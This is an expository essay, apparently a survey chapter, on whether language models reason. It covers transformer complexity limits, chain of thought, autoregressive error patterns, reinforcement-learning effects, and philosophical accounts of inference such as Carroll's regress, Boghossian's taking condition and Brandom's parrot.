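*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a tighter limit for transformers that store each number with a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does. These transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class of problems solvable when the circuits have no MAJORITY gates. The cup problem is known to lie outside AC⁰, so the proof that these transformers cannot solve it does not depend on a conjecture.

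### What a chain of thought adds

A chain of thought lets the network do more steps in sequence. On the cup problem, the model can write down the new order after each instruction, so it only has to do one rearrangement at a time. Li, Liu and colleagues prove that with *T* intermediate tokens, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit with *T* gates can solve.

Merrill and Sabharwal work out how much chains of thought of different lengths add to what a transformer can compute. The middle column of the table gives the rough number of steps for a 1,000-token prompt, ignoring constant factors.

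| Steps written for a prompt of *n* tokens | If *n* = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | 10 | At most slightly more, and still not the one-way street problem |
| Proportional to *n* | 1,000 | Any finite-state machine, including the five cups |
| Proportional to *n*² | 1,000,000 | The one-way street problem |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Depends on the power | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of *n*, including Horn-clause deduction |

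The second row depends on a further unproven assumption, that a computer with memory for only a few positions in the street network cannot always tell whether a route exists.

Li, Liu and colleagues also trained transformers on the cup problem and on two others that seem to require sequential work: squaring a number repeatedly and evaluating a circuit of logic gates. Without a chain of thought, the transformers failed or needed many layers, whereas with one they succeeded once their depth passed a small threshold. Parallel circuits can handle modular addition, and even a very shallow network can do it without a chain.

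The theorems concern perfect performance on inputs of every length, so they allow a model to solve short problems in one pass. They also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal use an idealized form of attention in their positive results, and expect the longest chains to be impractical for a large model. Yang et al. (2026) point out in *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* that most such results treat a transformer as a device that accepts or rejects strings. They show that generating text token by token can increase what a transformer can express, and that making its output probabilistic can break equivalences that otherwise hold.

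Even so, the results give a reason to distrust a model's immediate answer to a long deduction, because the model computes that answer in a fixed number of stages. This limit no longer applies when the model writes intermediate tokens first. Højer remarks that nobody knows whether language models can enforce logical structures even in principle, but the results show that an idealized transformer with a long enough chain of thought can check a proof against fixed rules, since a computer can do so in a reasonable number of steps.

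### Simple predictors can compute almost anything

The power of a chain of thought doesn't depend on the transformer design. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) studies linear predictors, which score each possible next token with a weighted sum of the tokens before it and pick the highest score. In a single step, such a predictor can't compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

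A linear next-token predictor can compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, if it writes one intermediate token. For inputs *a* and *b*, it first writes *c*, which is 1 if *a* + *b* ≥ 2 and 0 otherwise. It then outputs 1 if *a* + *b* − 2*c* ≥ 1 and 0 otherwise. When both inputs are 1, *c* is 1 and *a* + *b* − 2*c* is 0, so the output is 0. When only one input is 1, *c* is 0 and *a* + *b* − 2*c* is 1, so the output is 1. Malach's proof extends this idea to whole circuits, with one token for each gate. So for any function a computer can compute efficiently, there is a set of training texts from which a linear next-token predictor will learn a close approximation.

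Malach trained a simple network with no attention on three quarters of all pairs of four-digit numbers, with every step of the multiplication written out. The network then gave the exact product for 96.9 percent of 1,000 pairs it had not seen. GPT-4 scored 5.3 percent in an earlier study. Comparing a specialized network with a general-purpose model favors the specialized one, but Malach's result shows that a plain next-token predictor can learn a procedure and apply it to new numbers.

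This counts against the strong reading of step 2 in the argument from mechanism, that nothing that works by predicting tokens can reason. If reasoning means carrying out a procedure that a computer could run efficiently, a next-token predictor can carry it out. Critics can still hold, as Searle did, that running a procedure is never enough.

The theorem is less helpful for showing that actual models reason, because it requires training texts from a system that already performs the computation and writes out every intermediate step. Internet text contains some worked solutions but leaves out most of the work of finding them. Malach introduces the term "length complexity" for the number of intermediate tokens a predictor needs to learn a given kind of problem, and acknowledges that collecting data with these steps may be expensive or impossible.

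### Errors that the training objective predicted

Knowing how developers train a model can also help predict its mistakes. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system shaped by next-word prediction would do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They also expected it to do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, and somewhat better on likely inputs than on unlikely ones.

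"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks chosen because they were expected to produce errors. When GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet, it was right 51 percent of the time if the answer was a likely sentence and 13 percent if it was an unlikely string of words. When it reversed a list of words, it was right 97 percent of the time if the answer was likely and 53 percent if it was unlikely.

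The wrong answers were often fluent. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a cipher with a shift of 13, which appears over 100 times more often in internet text than a shift of 12. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

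These results are the best support for the view that models remain next-word predictors underneath. McCoy and colleagues recommend thinking of a model doing mathematics as a statistical next-word prediction system applied to mathematics. But a bias toward likely text can't explain the 13 percent of unlikely strings that GPT-4 decoded correctly. The results fit a system that partly decodes the cipher and fills in what it can't work out with likely text.

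A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On the shift cipher, o1 scored 92 percent on the most likely answers and 47 percent on the least likely. Its performance on rare tasks had improved much more. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9 percent of the time, against 100 percent for first letters, though second letters took far more tokens.

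Some of this evenness came from the tasks being too easy. When McCoy and colleagues asked o1 to sort words that all began with "i", it did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. They suggest the remaining effect may arise because the model is biased toward likely text while writing its chain of thought, or toward chains that end in plausible-sounding answers.

No one seems to have published a direct repetition of these tests on models from 2025 or 2026, but two later benchmarks are related. *CipherBank* (2025) measured how often models decrypted messages exactly and how closely their wrong answers resembled the original text. Chat models such as DeepSeek-V3 tended to produce coherent but wrong text. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o1 often came close but got some characters wrong, which the paper takes as a sign that they understood the cipher but made mistakes in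 applying it.

*EsoLang-Bench* (2026) gave 80 programming problems to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. In deliberately odd languages that few people use, the highest score was 11.2 percent, in Befunge-98. The drop is much larger than any that McCoy and colleagues found, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rarity. A shift of 12 is no harder than a shift of 13, whereas a program can be much harder to write in an odd language than in Python, for people as well as models.

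The 11.2 percent may not be a lasting limit either. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) reports that coding agents, which are language models set up to write and run programs, handle unfamiliar languages by writing code that generates the code they need.

### When reinforcement learning replaces prediction

Højer's claim about the training objective applies best to pretraining. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the reward is typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for any other, regardless of the words the model uses to reach it.

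*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mathematically compares the objective of standard reinforcement learning with one like that of pretraining. Let *p* be the probability that a model solves a given problem. The first objective is to raise the average of *p*, while the second would be to raise the average of log *p*. The slope of log *p* is 1/*p*, so the logarithmic objective gives much more weight to problems the model rarely solves. A small improvement on a problem it solves one time in a hundred counts 100 times as much as it does under standard reinforcement learning.

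A model can lose this reward by making mistakes in logic. But the reward checks only the final answer, not the steps, so a model can also earn it with an invalid argument that happens to end correctly. Reinforcement learning of this kind favors whatever procedures produce right answers on the training problems, whether or not they follow rules of inference.

Some methods use reinforcement learning to train a model to predict text. *BOW* (2025) describes earlier methods that reward a model for writing a chain of thought that leads to the actual next word. If a text continues "Mary is a" with "nurse", this reward favors a chain of thought that treats "nurse" as the only possibility, although "doctor" would also fit. BOW instead trains the model to describe the range of plausible next words. In all these methods, the model's task is still to predict text, and it uses the chain of thought to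 do so.

Reinforcement learning can also change what a model's probabilities mean. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probabilities of uncertain outcomes. Standard group relative policy optimization made the models extremely overconfident. Training without the step that rescales rewards within each group of answers produced probabilities that matched how often the outcomes occurred. A probability of 0.95 for a conclusion may therefore reflect the training algorithm more than the strength of the premises, which matters when measuring inferential invariance.

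Higher scores after reinforcement learning are not always evidence of better reasoning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) examined training with random rewards, which don't depend on whether an answer is right. On MATH-500, a widely used set of mathematics problems, the model gave high probabilities to the digits of the final answers before and after this training, which suggests it had memorized them. On newly generated calculations, the probabilities were more spread out and random rewards didn't help.

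A model's answers can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) collected 256 answers to each question from two small Qwen models before and after reinforcement learning. The answers became more uniform at every level of difficulty, including on questions the original models almost never got right. On those questions, the trained models often repeated the same wrong answer.

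## What philosophers require of an inference

Neither consistency nor accuracy alone shows that a model reasons, since it can repeat the same wrong answer or reach the right one through an invalid argument. Philosophers usually approach the question through inference, a single step from some beliefs to another, and ask what distinguishes it from one thought merely following another. Some of their criteria are much stricter than others, and machines can meet the less strict ones fairly easily.

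In his 1986 book *Change in View*, Gilbert Harman distinguished implication from reasoning. Implication is a relation between statements, and holds whether or not anyone has thought of them. Reasoning is something a person does, and may lead them to adopt new beliefs or give up old ones. Suppose someone believes that the bakery is open whenever its lights are on, and sees that the lights are on. It follows that the bakery is open. But if a sign on the door says it is closed, the rule, the observation and the sign can't all be right, and logic doesn't determine which to reject. A sensible person would probably give up the rule about the lights.

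Harman also pointed out that people have no reason to draw most of the conclusions that follow from their beliefs. "The lights are on" implies "the lights are on or the moon is made of cheese", and collecting such consequences would leave a mind little room for anything else. Even someone who discovers a contradiction in their beliefs may reasonably keep those beliefs until they find out which one is wrong.

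### Carroll's regress

Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" shows why a stock of true statements is not enough for an inference. It begins with two premises and a conclusion:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force him to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C, has Achilles write it in a notebook, and still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then needs D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and months later he is still writing down further premises of this kind.

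Each addition only lengthens the list of premises, and Achilles still has to get the Tortoise from the list to Z. Philosophers usually conclude that a reasoner must follow some rules without first stating them as premises. Theorem provers work this way, storing their premises as data and their rules of inference in the program that acts on the data. If an engineer moved every rule into the data, the program could no longer derive anything.

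The regress is also relevant to the forum exchange of February 2026, in which zalgotext objected that the model had needed sixteen rules in its prompt. Those rules were premises. The model's ability to apply them to a half-filled cup can't have come entirely from the prompt, because the model would also have had to apply any seventeenth rule about how to use the other sixteen.

### Causes that are not reasons

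In *What is inference?*, Paul Boghossian (2012) starts with an example. He wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained last night, the streets are wet, and he concludes that the streets are wet. This step follows modus ponens, the rule that leads from P and "if P, then Q" to Q. An inference requires more than having the last thought after the others, since unrelated thoughts follow one another all the time.

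Earlier thoughts can also cause a later one without the thinker inferring it from them. Boghossian borrows an example from Alvin Plantinga, in which a man sees Aline and believes that he sees her. The belief makes him drop his coffee, which stains his shirt, and he comes to believe his shirt is stained. His belief about Aline helped cause his belief about the shirt, but it wasn't his reason for it. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

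A more direct cause would not solve the problem. Boghossian also imagines a habitually depressed person in whom the thought "I am having so much fun" regularly and immediately causes the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. This person isn't inferring anything, because they don't regard their fun as evidence of suffering.

Boghossian therefore proposes the taking condition. A person who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion, and draw the conclusion because of that. He adapts the idea from the logician Gottlob Frege, but doesn't require the premises to actually support the conclusion, since people also infer badly. He admits that the condition doesn't solve the problem of deviant causes, because the taking still has to cause the conclusion in the right way.

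One argument for the condition is that it explains the difference between deductive and inductive reasoning. A mathematician should worry if someone points out that her argument isn't deductively valid, but a scientist who meant only to show that the conclusion was probable need not. The difference seems to be in how each takes the premises to support the conclusion.

Boghossian's other argument uses Fermat's last theorem, which he treats as following from the Peano axioms, the basic axioms of arithmetic. Someone who claimed to go straight from the axioms to the theorem, without knowing Andrew Wiles's proof, would not seem to be inferring it, because an ordinary person can't see the axioms as supporting the theorem without the steps in between. If that is right, a step can be valid without being an inference.

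### What taking could consist in

The taking condition is hard to state without making it too demanding. If it requires a belief about how one's own beliefs justify each other, it seems to exclude children. Boghossian describes a boy playing hide-and-seek who sees his friend's bicycle leaning against a tree. The boy thinks his friend wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, and concludes that his friend must be behind the hedge. This looks like reasoning, but the boy may have no concept of a premise or justification.

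Philip Pettit, whom Boghossian quotes, accepts a demanding requirement of this sort. He thinks a reasoner must be able to ask whether propositions are consistent or follow from one another, and to let the answers guide its beliefs. He describes robots that can't ask such questions and concludes that they can't reason. His requirement less clearly excludes reasoning models, which can write "does this follow?" in a chain of thought and then revise their reasoning. Whether that amounts to asking oneself the question depends on how the written steps affect the answer.

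A less demanding proposal requires only a belief in the matching conditional, that if it rained, and if rain would mean wet streets, then the streets are wet. But this is the same kind of statement as C in Carroll's dialogue, so treating it as a premise starts the regress. Boghossian considers treating it as a background belief instead. He objects that a conclusion is based on its premises but not on background beliefs, and that an account of inference has to explain this basing.

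Taking also can't consist in what people would say if asked for their reasons. Their answer may be very good evidence of why they reached a conclusion, but Boghossian argues that it can't make something their reason, because a reason must already have helped to cause the conclusion. The same caution applies to a chatbot that explains its answer on request.

Boghossian also finds a regress in the most natural proposal, that taking premises to support a conclusion consists in following a rule of inference. Suppose a person's rule is to answer any email that needs an answer as soon as it arrives. To follow this rule, rather than answer promptly by chance, the person has to grasp it, notice that such an email has arrived, and conclude that now is the time to answer. Drawing that conclusion is itself an inference. If every inference requires following a rule, and following any rule requires an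 inference, nobody could ever make a first inference.

Treating rule-following as a mere disposition to reach the right conclusions would avoid the regress, but Boghossian thinks this leaves out guidance, since the rule is supposed to explain why the person has the disposition. He treats rule-following as something that can't be analyzed further, and suggests that reasoning may be as hard to fit into a scientific picture of the world as consciousness is.

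Some philosophers see this result as a reason to give up the taking condition. Wright (2012) agrees that Boghossian's assessment follows if every account of inference must satisfy the condition, but he rejects the condition. He defends this by comparing inference with rational action. A person who opens an umbrella because it is raining acts for a reason, and doesn't seem to need a further judgment that rain is a reason to open umbrellas. *Inference Without the Taking Condition* holds that an inference needs only the right kind of causal dependence between a person's representations of the premises and of the conclusion. This avoids demanding too much of inference, but leaves open which kind of dependence is right.

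*Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) also criticizes the taking condition, arguing that it is attractive only because it appears to explain why it seems absurd to say "It rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think so." The absurdity resembles Moore's paradox, in which it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it" even though both halves could be true. The paper argues that an account of inference has to explain this kind of absurdity.

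Other philosophers keep part of the condition. Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, rejects the rule-following model because he thinks reasoning has to reflect the reasoner's own view of the evidence. Shea (2024), in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, agrees that people who infer have some appreciation that the conclusion follows, but thinks this appreciation is a feeling rather than a belief.

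In a later paper, Boghossian himself says that quick inferences like the one about rain seem to involve no separate state of taking, though an adult could form one. Many ordinary human inferences therefore wouldn't meet a strict version of the condition, which makes that version hard to use against machines.

### Rules built into the architecture

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, propose a definition that doesn't require conscious taking. On their account, a step from one thought to another is an inference when it meets three conditions:

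1. Both thoughts have parts arranged in a definite structure, as sentences do and pictures do not.
2. The thinker's mental architecture has a built-in rule, and the step happens because the structures of the two thoughts fit that rule.
3. Nothing else intervenes to produce the second thought.

A rule is built into a system's architecture if, whenever the system has a thought that fits the rule's "if" part, it produces one that fits the "then" part unless something interferes. The system doesn't have to represent the rule, so Carroll's regress doesn't arise. To count as inference, the transition must also follow a logical rule, one that applies whatever the thoughts are about. A system wired to go from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" follows a rule but isn't inferring, because that rule depends on what the thoughts are about.

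Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite evidence that people make such inferences unconsciously. In one experiment, people saw a statement of the form "if P, then Q" for 2.5 seconds, followed by P for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice. This made Q easier to process. When the experimenters flashed Q instead, P became no easier to process. A simple association between P and Q would probably have helped in both directions, so the result suggests that people apply modus ponens automatically.

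The two philosophers distinguish inference from association by how each responds to evidence. Someone who learns that bananas are red, and that the yellow ones they saw were part of a prank, will stop inferring that a banana is yellow. Such evidence doesn't break an association. Weakening the link between two thoughts requires repeatedly presenting one without the other (extinction) or changing its value from positive to negative or the reverse (counterconditioning).

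Some steps are valid only because of what their words mean. "Apples are red" entails "apples are colored", but no general rule leads from "X is Y" to "X is Z". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that a person infers the conclusion only by using the further thought that red things are colored, and that otherwise the step is an association. By the same standard, a system that answers "drive" to the car wash question has inferred the answer only if it used the unstated premise that the car must be at the car wash.

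The two philosophers apply the distinction between competence and performance to built-in rules. A system can have a rule and still break it often, because another system interrupts or something fails at a lower level. But a system that goes from "short distance" to "walk" by association hasn't made even a faulty inference, because no rule produced the answer. An error rate alone therefore can't show whether a system has a rule, so a tester also has to find out what causes the errors.

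Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reserve explicit taking for a richer kind of inference, in which the thinker is also disposed to endorse the step by thinking something of the form "P, therefore Q". They imagine a logician who rejects modus ponens in theory, though her mind still follows it. She draws the same conclusions as everyone else but wouldn't endorse the steps that lead to them.

Of these accounts, this one makes it easiest to see how a machine could infer. Training might produce a transformer that has modus ponens as a rule in this sense, even though engineers don't write it in. But the account assumes that thoughts have a sentence-like structure, which some philosophers and psychologists deny even for people.

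### Whether language models only associate

Gottlieb and colleagues apply these accounts to language models. They begin with the argument by Stoljar and Zhang that they reject:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. Therefore, language models do not think.

Being rational here means making mostly correct inferences, and an inference is correct when its premises support its conclusion. Stoljar and Zhang defend step 2 by arguing that a model's beliefs, if it had any, would be about statistical patterns among tokens, and that such beliefs don't support conclusions about the world.

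Gottlieb and colleagues deny step 1. A student who makes a mistake in a proof has still inferred something, and anyone who infers is thinking, so a system that always reasoned badly would still be a thinker, though an irrational one. They argue that all the main accounts of inference allow this. On Boghossian's account, a person can wrongly take a premise to support a conclusion. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, an architecture could contain a bad rule, such as going from Q and "if P, then Q" to P.

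Cameron Buckner views inference as a refined form of association, in which a thinker judges that a new case resembles earlier ones. In his example, lions have learned that giraffes are safe to attack when stuck in a sandy riverbed. A lioness that misjudges the depth of the sand and gets kicked has still made an inference. Buckner doesn't draw a sharp line between association and inference, so on his view a model that worked by association might still infer.

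Gottlieb and colleagues' own thesis is that if models think at all, they probably think only by association. They don't claim that models do think, and they assume for the sake of argument that models have states that represent the world. They accept that a network of weighted connections could also carry out other mental processes, so they don't infer that models must be associative from the fact that neural networks consist of such connections.

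Their test looks at what can change a transition between two thoughts. They quote Mandelbaum's example of a person who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish. Even after learning that someone had poisoned that fish, the person will still feel sick at the smell of lutefisk. So if extinction and counterconditioning can directly change a transition, but giving reasons cannot, the transition is probably associative. They then classify four ways of changing what a language model does.

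| Method | Example | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining | A model that always continues "sleep" with "furiously" trains on Wikipedia and learns other continuations | Extinction |
| Training on human ratings | Raters give low scores to "that's a stupid question" until the model stops writing it | Counterconditioning |
| Changing the temperature | A higher setting produces more varied answers to "Where is Paris?" | Not a direct change to a particular transition |
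| Chatting | A user points out that Baltimore is not in Texas | Not a change by reasons |

Chatting is the hardest case for Gottlieb and colleagues. A user can give a model what look like reasons, and the model responds appropriately. Given that 1, 2 and 3 go with 3, 5 and 7, a model can also work out that 4 goes with 9. They concede that this doesn't look much like associative learning. But they argue that acting on a reason requires believing it, that a model's beliefs would be stored in its weights, and that a conversation doesn't change the weights, so a statement in the prompt can't become the model's reason for anything.

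This argument seems to rely on too strict a standard for belief. A person with severe amnesia can hear two premises and draw the conclusion before forgetting them. The premises only have to be available while the person is thinking, and text in a prompt is available to a model in the same way. Gottlieb and colleagues could reply that the person has temporary beliefs, but they would then have to explain why a prompt can't produce such beliefs in a model, whose internal activity changes with every token it reads.

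Their classification of training is also weak evidence for association. Developers change a network's weights in the same way whatever the weights compute. If training had left modus ponens in a network, further training could remove it, and this would also look like extinction. The case for the thesis therefore depends mainly on chatting. If a single sentence in a prompt reliably changes a conclusion when it should, and only then, the transition depends on more than repeated pairing.

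Gottlieb and colleagues also cite studies suggesting that transformers don't handle variables as logical rules require, and that their representations may lack the structure of sentences. If these findings hold up, models can't make inferences, on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account. Gottlieb and colleagues don't base their thesis on these findings, partly because structured representations wouldn't be enough to show that a model infers, since an association can also connect two structured thoughts.

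### The parrot that says "red"

Wilfrid Sellars argued in 1956 that to describe someone as knowing something is to place them in "the logical space of reasons", in which people justify what they say. Robert Brandom developed this idea with the example of a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at red things. The parrot may be as reliable as a person, but only the person is committed to the thing being colored and not green, and can be asked how they know. On Brandom's account, the parrot doesn't have the concept of red, because that requires a practical grasp of what follows from calling something red, what would justify it and what it excludes.

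Brandom's parrot and the "stochastic parrot" have nearly opposite weaknesses. Brandom's parrot responds reliably to objects but can't draw any consequences. A text-only language model has no direct contact with red things, but it readily goes from "red" to "colored" and can offer reasons when asked.

It is less clear whether a model commits itself to anything. For Brandom, a commitment is a status that speakers give each other and keep track of. Someone who makes a claim has to defend it, withdraw it or accept what follows from it, and otherwise loses credibility. Users can hold a chatbot to its claims within a conversation, but a new conversation often begins with no record of the old one, and the model has no obvious stake in being believed. If commitment is a role in a social practice, people could perhaps extend it to machines that play the role well enough, but if it requires caring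 about being right, improving a model's answers wouldn't be enough.

### Judging ends as well as means

A Kantian objection concerns goals. In a 2026 essay for Aeon, quoted at length in Science and Culture Today, the philosopher Sasha Mudd describes a lecture in which a computer scientist explained that language models optimize and get better at it through experience, and called this intelligence. To Mudd, this resembles David Hume's view that reason is "the slave of the passions", meaning that desires set people's goals and reason only finds ways to reach them.

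Immanuel Kant thought that a rational being can also use reason to judge goals. As Mudd explains his view, such a being can ask whether a goal is justified, whether someone can will it without contradiction, and whether pursuing it treats other people as persons or as tools. She adds that a rational being can propose a future that has never existed and act to bring it about, while a merely mechanical being is pushed by its earlier states. On the car wash question, a Humean reasoner works out that the car has to be driven there, and a Kantian reasoner can also ask whether washing it is a good enough reason to use the water.

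Philosophers disagree about whether people can judge ends by reason alone. In a debate about Hume in Prospect magazine, Julian Baggini argued that wanting human happiness is no more or less rational than wanting human extinction, and that sympathy makes people prefer happiness. His opponent replied that reason plays a part in choosing goals. If Baggini is right, no one would meet the Kantian requirement.

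The objection also has limited bearing on inference. Someone who concludes from last night's rain that the streets are wet isn't judging any ends, and Boghossian explicitly sets practical reasoning aside. A system could therefore lack reason in Kant's full sense and still draw inferences.

Language models can produce judgments about goals, such as criticizing a plan as cruel or refusing to help with it. A Kantian can reply that these standards come from the developers. Yuk Hui makes a similar point in an interview summarized in Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui*. In his view, a machine by definition cannot have Kantian autonomy, which means giving oneself laws on the basis of reason, because it always follows rules that someone else has imposed.

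A claim that is true by definition doesn't depend on evidence about any particular machine. People also get many of their standards from parents and teachers, so Hui needs to explain how people can make a standard their own in a way that machines can't. Mudd's remark about earlier states raises a similar problem, since brains are physical too. Kant held that a human action can belong to a chain of natural causes and still be free. A Kantian who accepts this about people has to explain why it couldn't also be true of a machine.

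### Where the structural criteria come from

The three structural criteria capture parts of these accounts that an outsider can test.

Validity is a criterion from the study of implication, and a tester can often check it without knowing anything about the system. But it leaves out much good reasoning. A doctor who infers an infection from a fever and a blood test may be reasoning well, even though the evidence doesn't guarantee the conclusion. Validity also doesn't depend on how the system reached the conclusion. A person who has memorized a proof can recite valid steps without following any of them, and someone who goes straight from the Peano axioms to Fermat's last theorem may take a valid step without making an inference.

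Premise-dependence comes from the requirement that the premises be the reasons for the conclusion, and testing for it can expose many deviant causes. The depressed person's thought about suffering fails the test because it depends on having fun, which is irrelevant to whether the world contains suffering. An association that happens to match a real connection is harder to detect. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe someone who eats a banana every morning and comes to associate "I will eat a banana tomorrow" with "I will eat something yellow tomorrow". If a plum replaces the banana, the thought of yellow no longer comes up, so the person appears to pass. Only changing the connecting premise reveals the association, for instance by convincing the person that tomorrow's banana will be red. A good test of premise-dependence therefore has to vary the connection as well as the topic.

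Consistency under reversal fits Brandom's account of commitment, since someone who makes a comparison is also committed to its reverse. It also fits Kant's account of how reason tests beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Account of Reason* illustrates this with a dreamer who believes they have won a lottery, then checks the winning numbers and finds that they don't match the ticket. The belief conflicts with the dreamer's other judgments, so it must be false. But consistent beliefs can all be false, and a database that stores every relation in both directions can give compatible answers without inferring one from the other. Harman also observed that a reasonable person may know that their beliefs conflict before knowing which to change.

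None of these criteria directly tests for taking, commitment or the ability to judge ends. Asking a system to justify its answer doesn't directly test for taking either, because a language model can easily write "therefore", and on Boghossian's view even a sincere explanation is only evidence of what someone's reasons were.

### A calculator and a theorem prover

Simple machines can satisfy the structural criteria. A pocket calculator gives 408 for 17 × 24. Changing 24 to 25 changes the answer to 425, and typing 024 instead of 24 leaves it at 408. The calculator also gives 17 for 408 ÷ 24. Its answers follow from the numbers by the rules of arithmetic, except for rounding errors, which can make a calculator return 0.9999999 for 1 ÷ 3 × 3.

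A theorem prover does the same for logic. It derives Q from P and "if P, then Q", but not from "if P, then Q" alone. Irrelevant premises don't change what follows, although many of them can slow the search until the program runs out of time. To pass the reversal test on distances, the prover needs a premise that "nearer" and "farther" are opposites.

Harman's distinction is clear in how a theorem prover and a person handle a contradiction. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. From "the car is at home", a prover can derive "the car is at home or the moon is made of cheese". If it also has the premise "the car is not at home", it can conclude that the moon is made of cheese. Both steps are valid, but a person who heard both claims about the car would want to know which one was wrong.

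| Requirement | Pocket calculator | Theorem prover |
|---|---|---|
| Valid steps | Yes, apart from rounding | Yes |
| Premise-dependence | Yes | Yes, if the search finishes |
| Consistency under reversal | Mostly | Yes, given the linking premise |
| A logical rule built into the architecture | No, its rules are about numbers | Yes, but only if its formulas count as thoughts |
| Dropping a premise that leads to a contradiction | No | Not without an added program |
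| Taking, commitment or judging ends | No | No |

Most people would hesitate to call a calculator a reasoner, but one could accept that it reasons within a narrow domain. *Bhatt Conjectures* (Bhatt, 2025) proposes a definition that makes reasoning relative to a class of problems. Under this definition, a system reasons about a class if it solves those problems in any logically equivalent form and usually solves problems that look unlike anything in its training data.

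Taken literally, Bhatt's definition excludes the calculator, because it can't read "seventeen times twenty-four". But the definition would also exclude a person given a logic puzzle in a language they don't know. If only restatements that the system can read count, the calculator passes that part of the definition. The requirement about training data hardly applies to the calculator, since nobody trained it on examples.

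The narrow-domain answer usefully replaces a single yes-or-no question with questions about which problems a system can reason about and how reliably. It also avoids requiring something that no test could detect. But it sets a bar so low that even a thermostat meets it, since a thermostat turns on the heat when the temperature falls, whatever the color of the walls. Anyone who gives this answer has to either exclude the thermostat by requiring rules that apply to many different contents, or accept that it reasons about one very small problem.

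The other response is that reasoning also requires generality or commitment. A general reasoner can apply the same rule to bakeries and triangles, and can supply unstated premises. A theorem prover can apply modus ponens to any subject, but usually only after someone has translated the problem into formulas and included every premise it needs. A language model accepts ordinary language on nearly any subject and often supplies missing premises, but its steps, unlike a theorem prover's, aren't guaranteed to be valid. If the calculator fails to reason because it isn't general enough, that objection hardly applies to language models, and they should be judged by how well they meet the structural criteria across different subjects.

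If commitment is what the calculator lacks, better scores on those tests can't settle the question. A model that stood by its claims under varied questioning would still show some of the behavior that commitment produces. But commitment seems to matter more for asserting than for inferring. A castaway who works out from the seaweed on a beach how high the tide will come is reasoning, though nobody is there to hold her to her conclusion. Brandom could reply that she learned her concepts in a community that held her to what she said. That explains how she became able to reason, but a system might acquire the same ability in another way.

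## Consistency under reversal

People can turn a question or an argument round in at least four ways, and a consistent reasoner should not treat them all alike.

| What changes | Example | What consistency requires |
|---|---|---|
| A relation becomes its converse | "Ann is Bob's mother" becomes "Bob is Ann's child" | Accept both or neither |
| A comparison swaps its terms | "Is X larger than Y?" becomes "Is Y larger than X?" | Opposite answers, or "no" to both if X and Y are equal |
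| An inference runs backward | "If it rained, the streets are wet" becomes "If the streets are not wet, it did not rain" or "If the streets are wet, it rained" | Accept the first new sentence, but don't infer the second |
| Premises change places | "If A, then B. If B, then C" becomes "If B, then C. If A, then B" | The same conclusion |

Swapping the names in a statement reliably keeps it true only when the relation is symmetric, such as being married. Motherhood is not symmetric, so reversing "Ann is Bob's mother" requires a different word, as in "Bob is Ann's child."

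An "if" sentence can be reversed in two ways. Contraposition swaps its two halves and negates both, and is always valid. Conversion only swaps them and is invalid. For example, "if it rained, the streets are wet" does not imply "if the streets are wet, it rained," since a street-cleaning truck could have wet them. A system that accepted every reversal would therefore reason badly.

### Systematicity

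In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain a basic feature of human thought they called systematicity. As *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) quotes them, the ability to understand some sentences is "intrinsically connected" to the ability to understand certain others. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". In general, anyone who can think that *a* stands in some relation to *b* can also think that *b* stands in that relation to *a*. The claim is about which thoughts a person can have, so it holds even if Mary does not love John.

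Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by saying that thoughts have parts. The two thoughts about John and Mary contain the same parts, put together by the same rule, so a mind that can build one can build the other. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) presents their argument as a dilemma for neural networks. A network without such structure would have to acquire each thought separately, so it couldn't reproduce the human pattern, while one that had it would only be a symbolic system built from different material.

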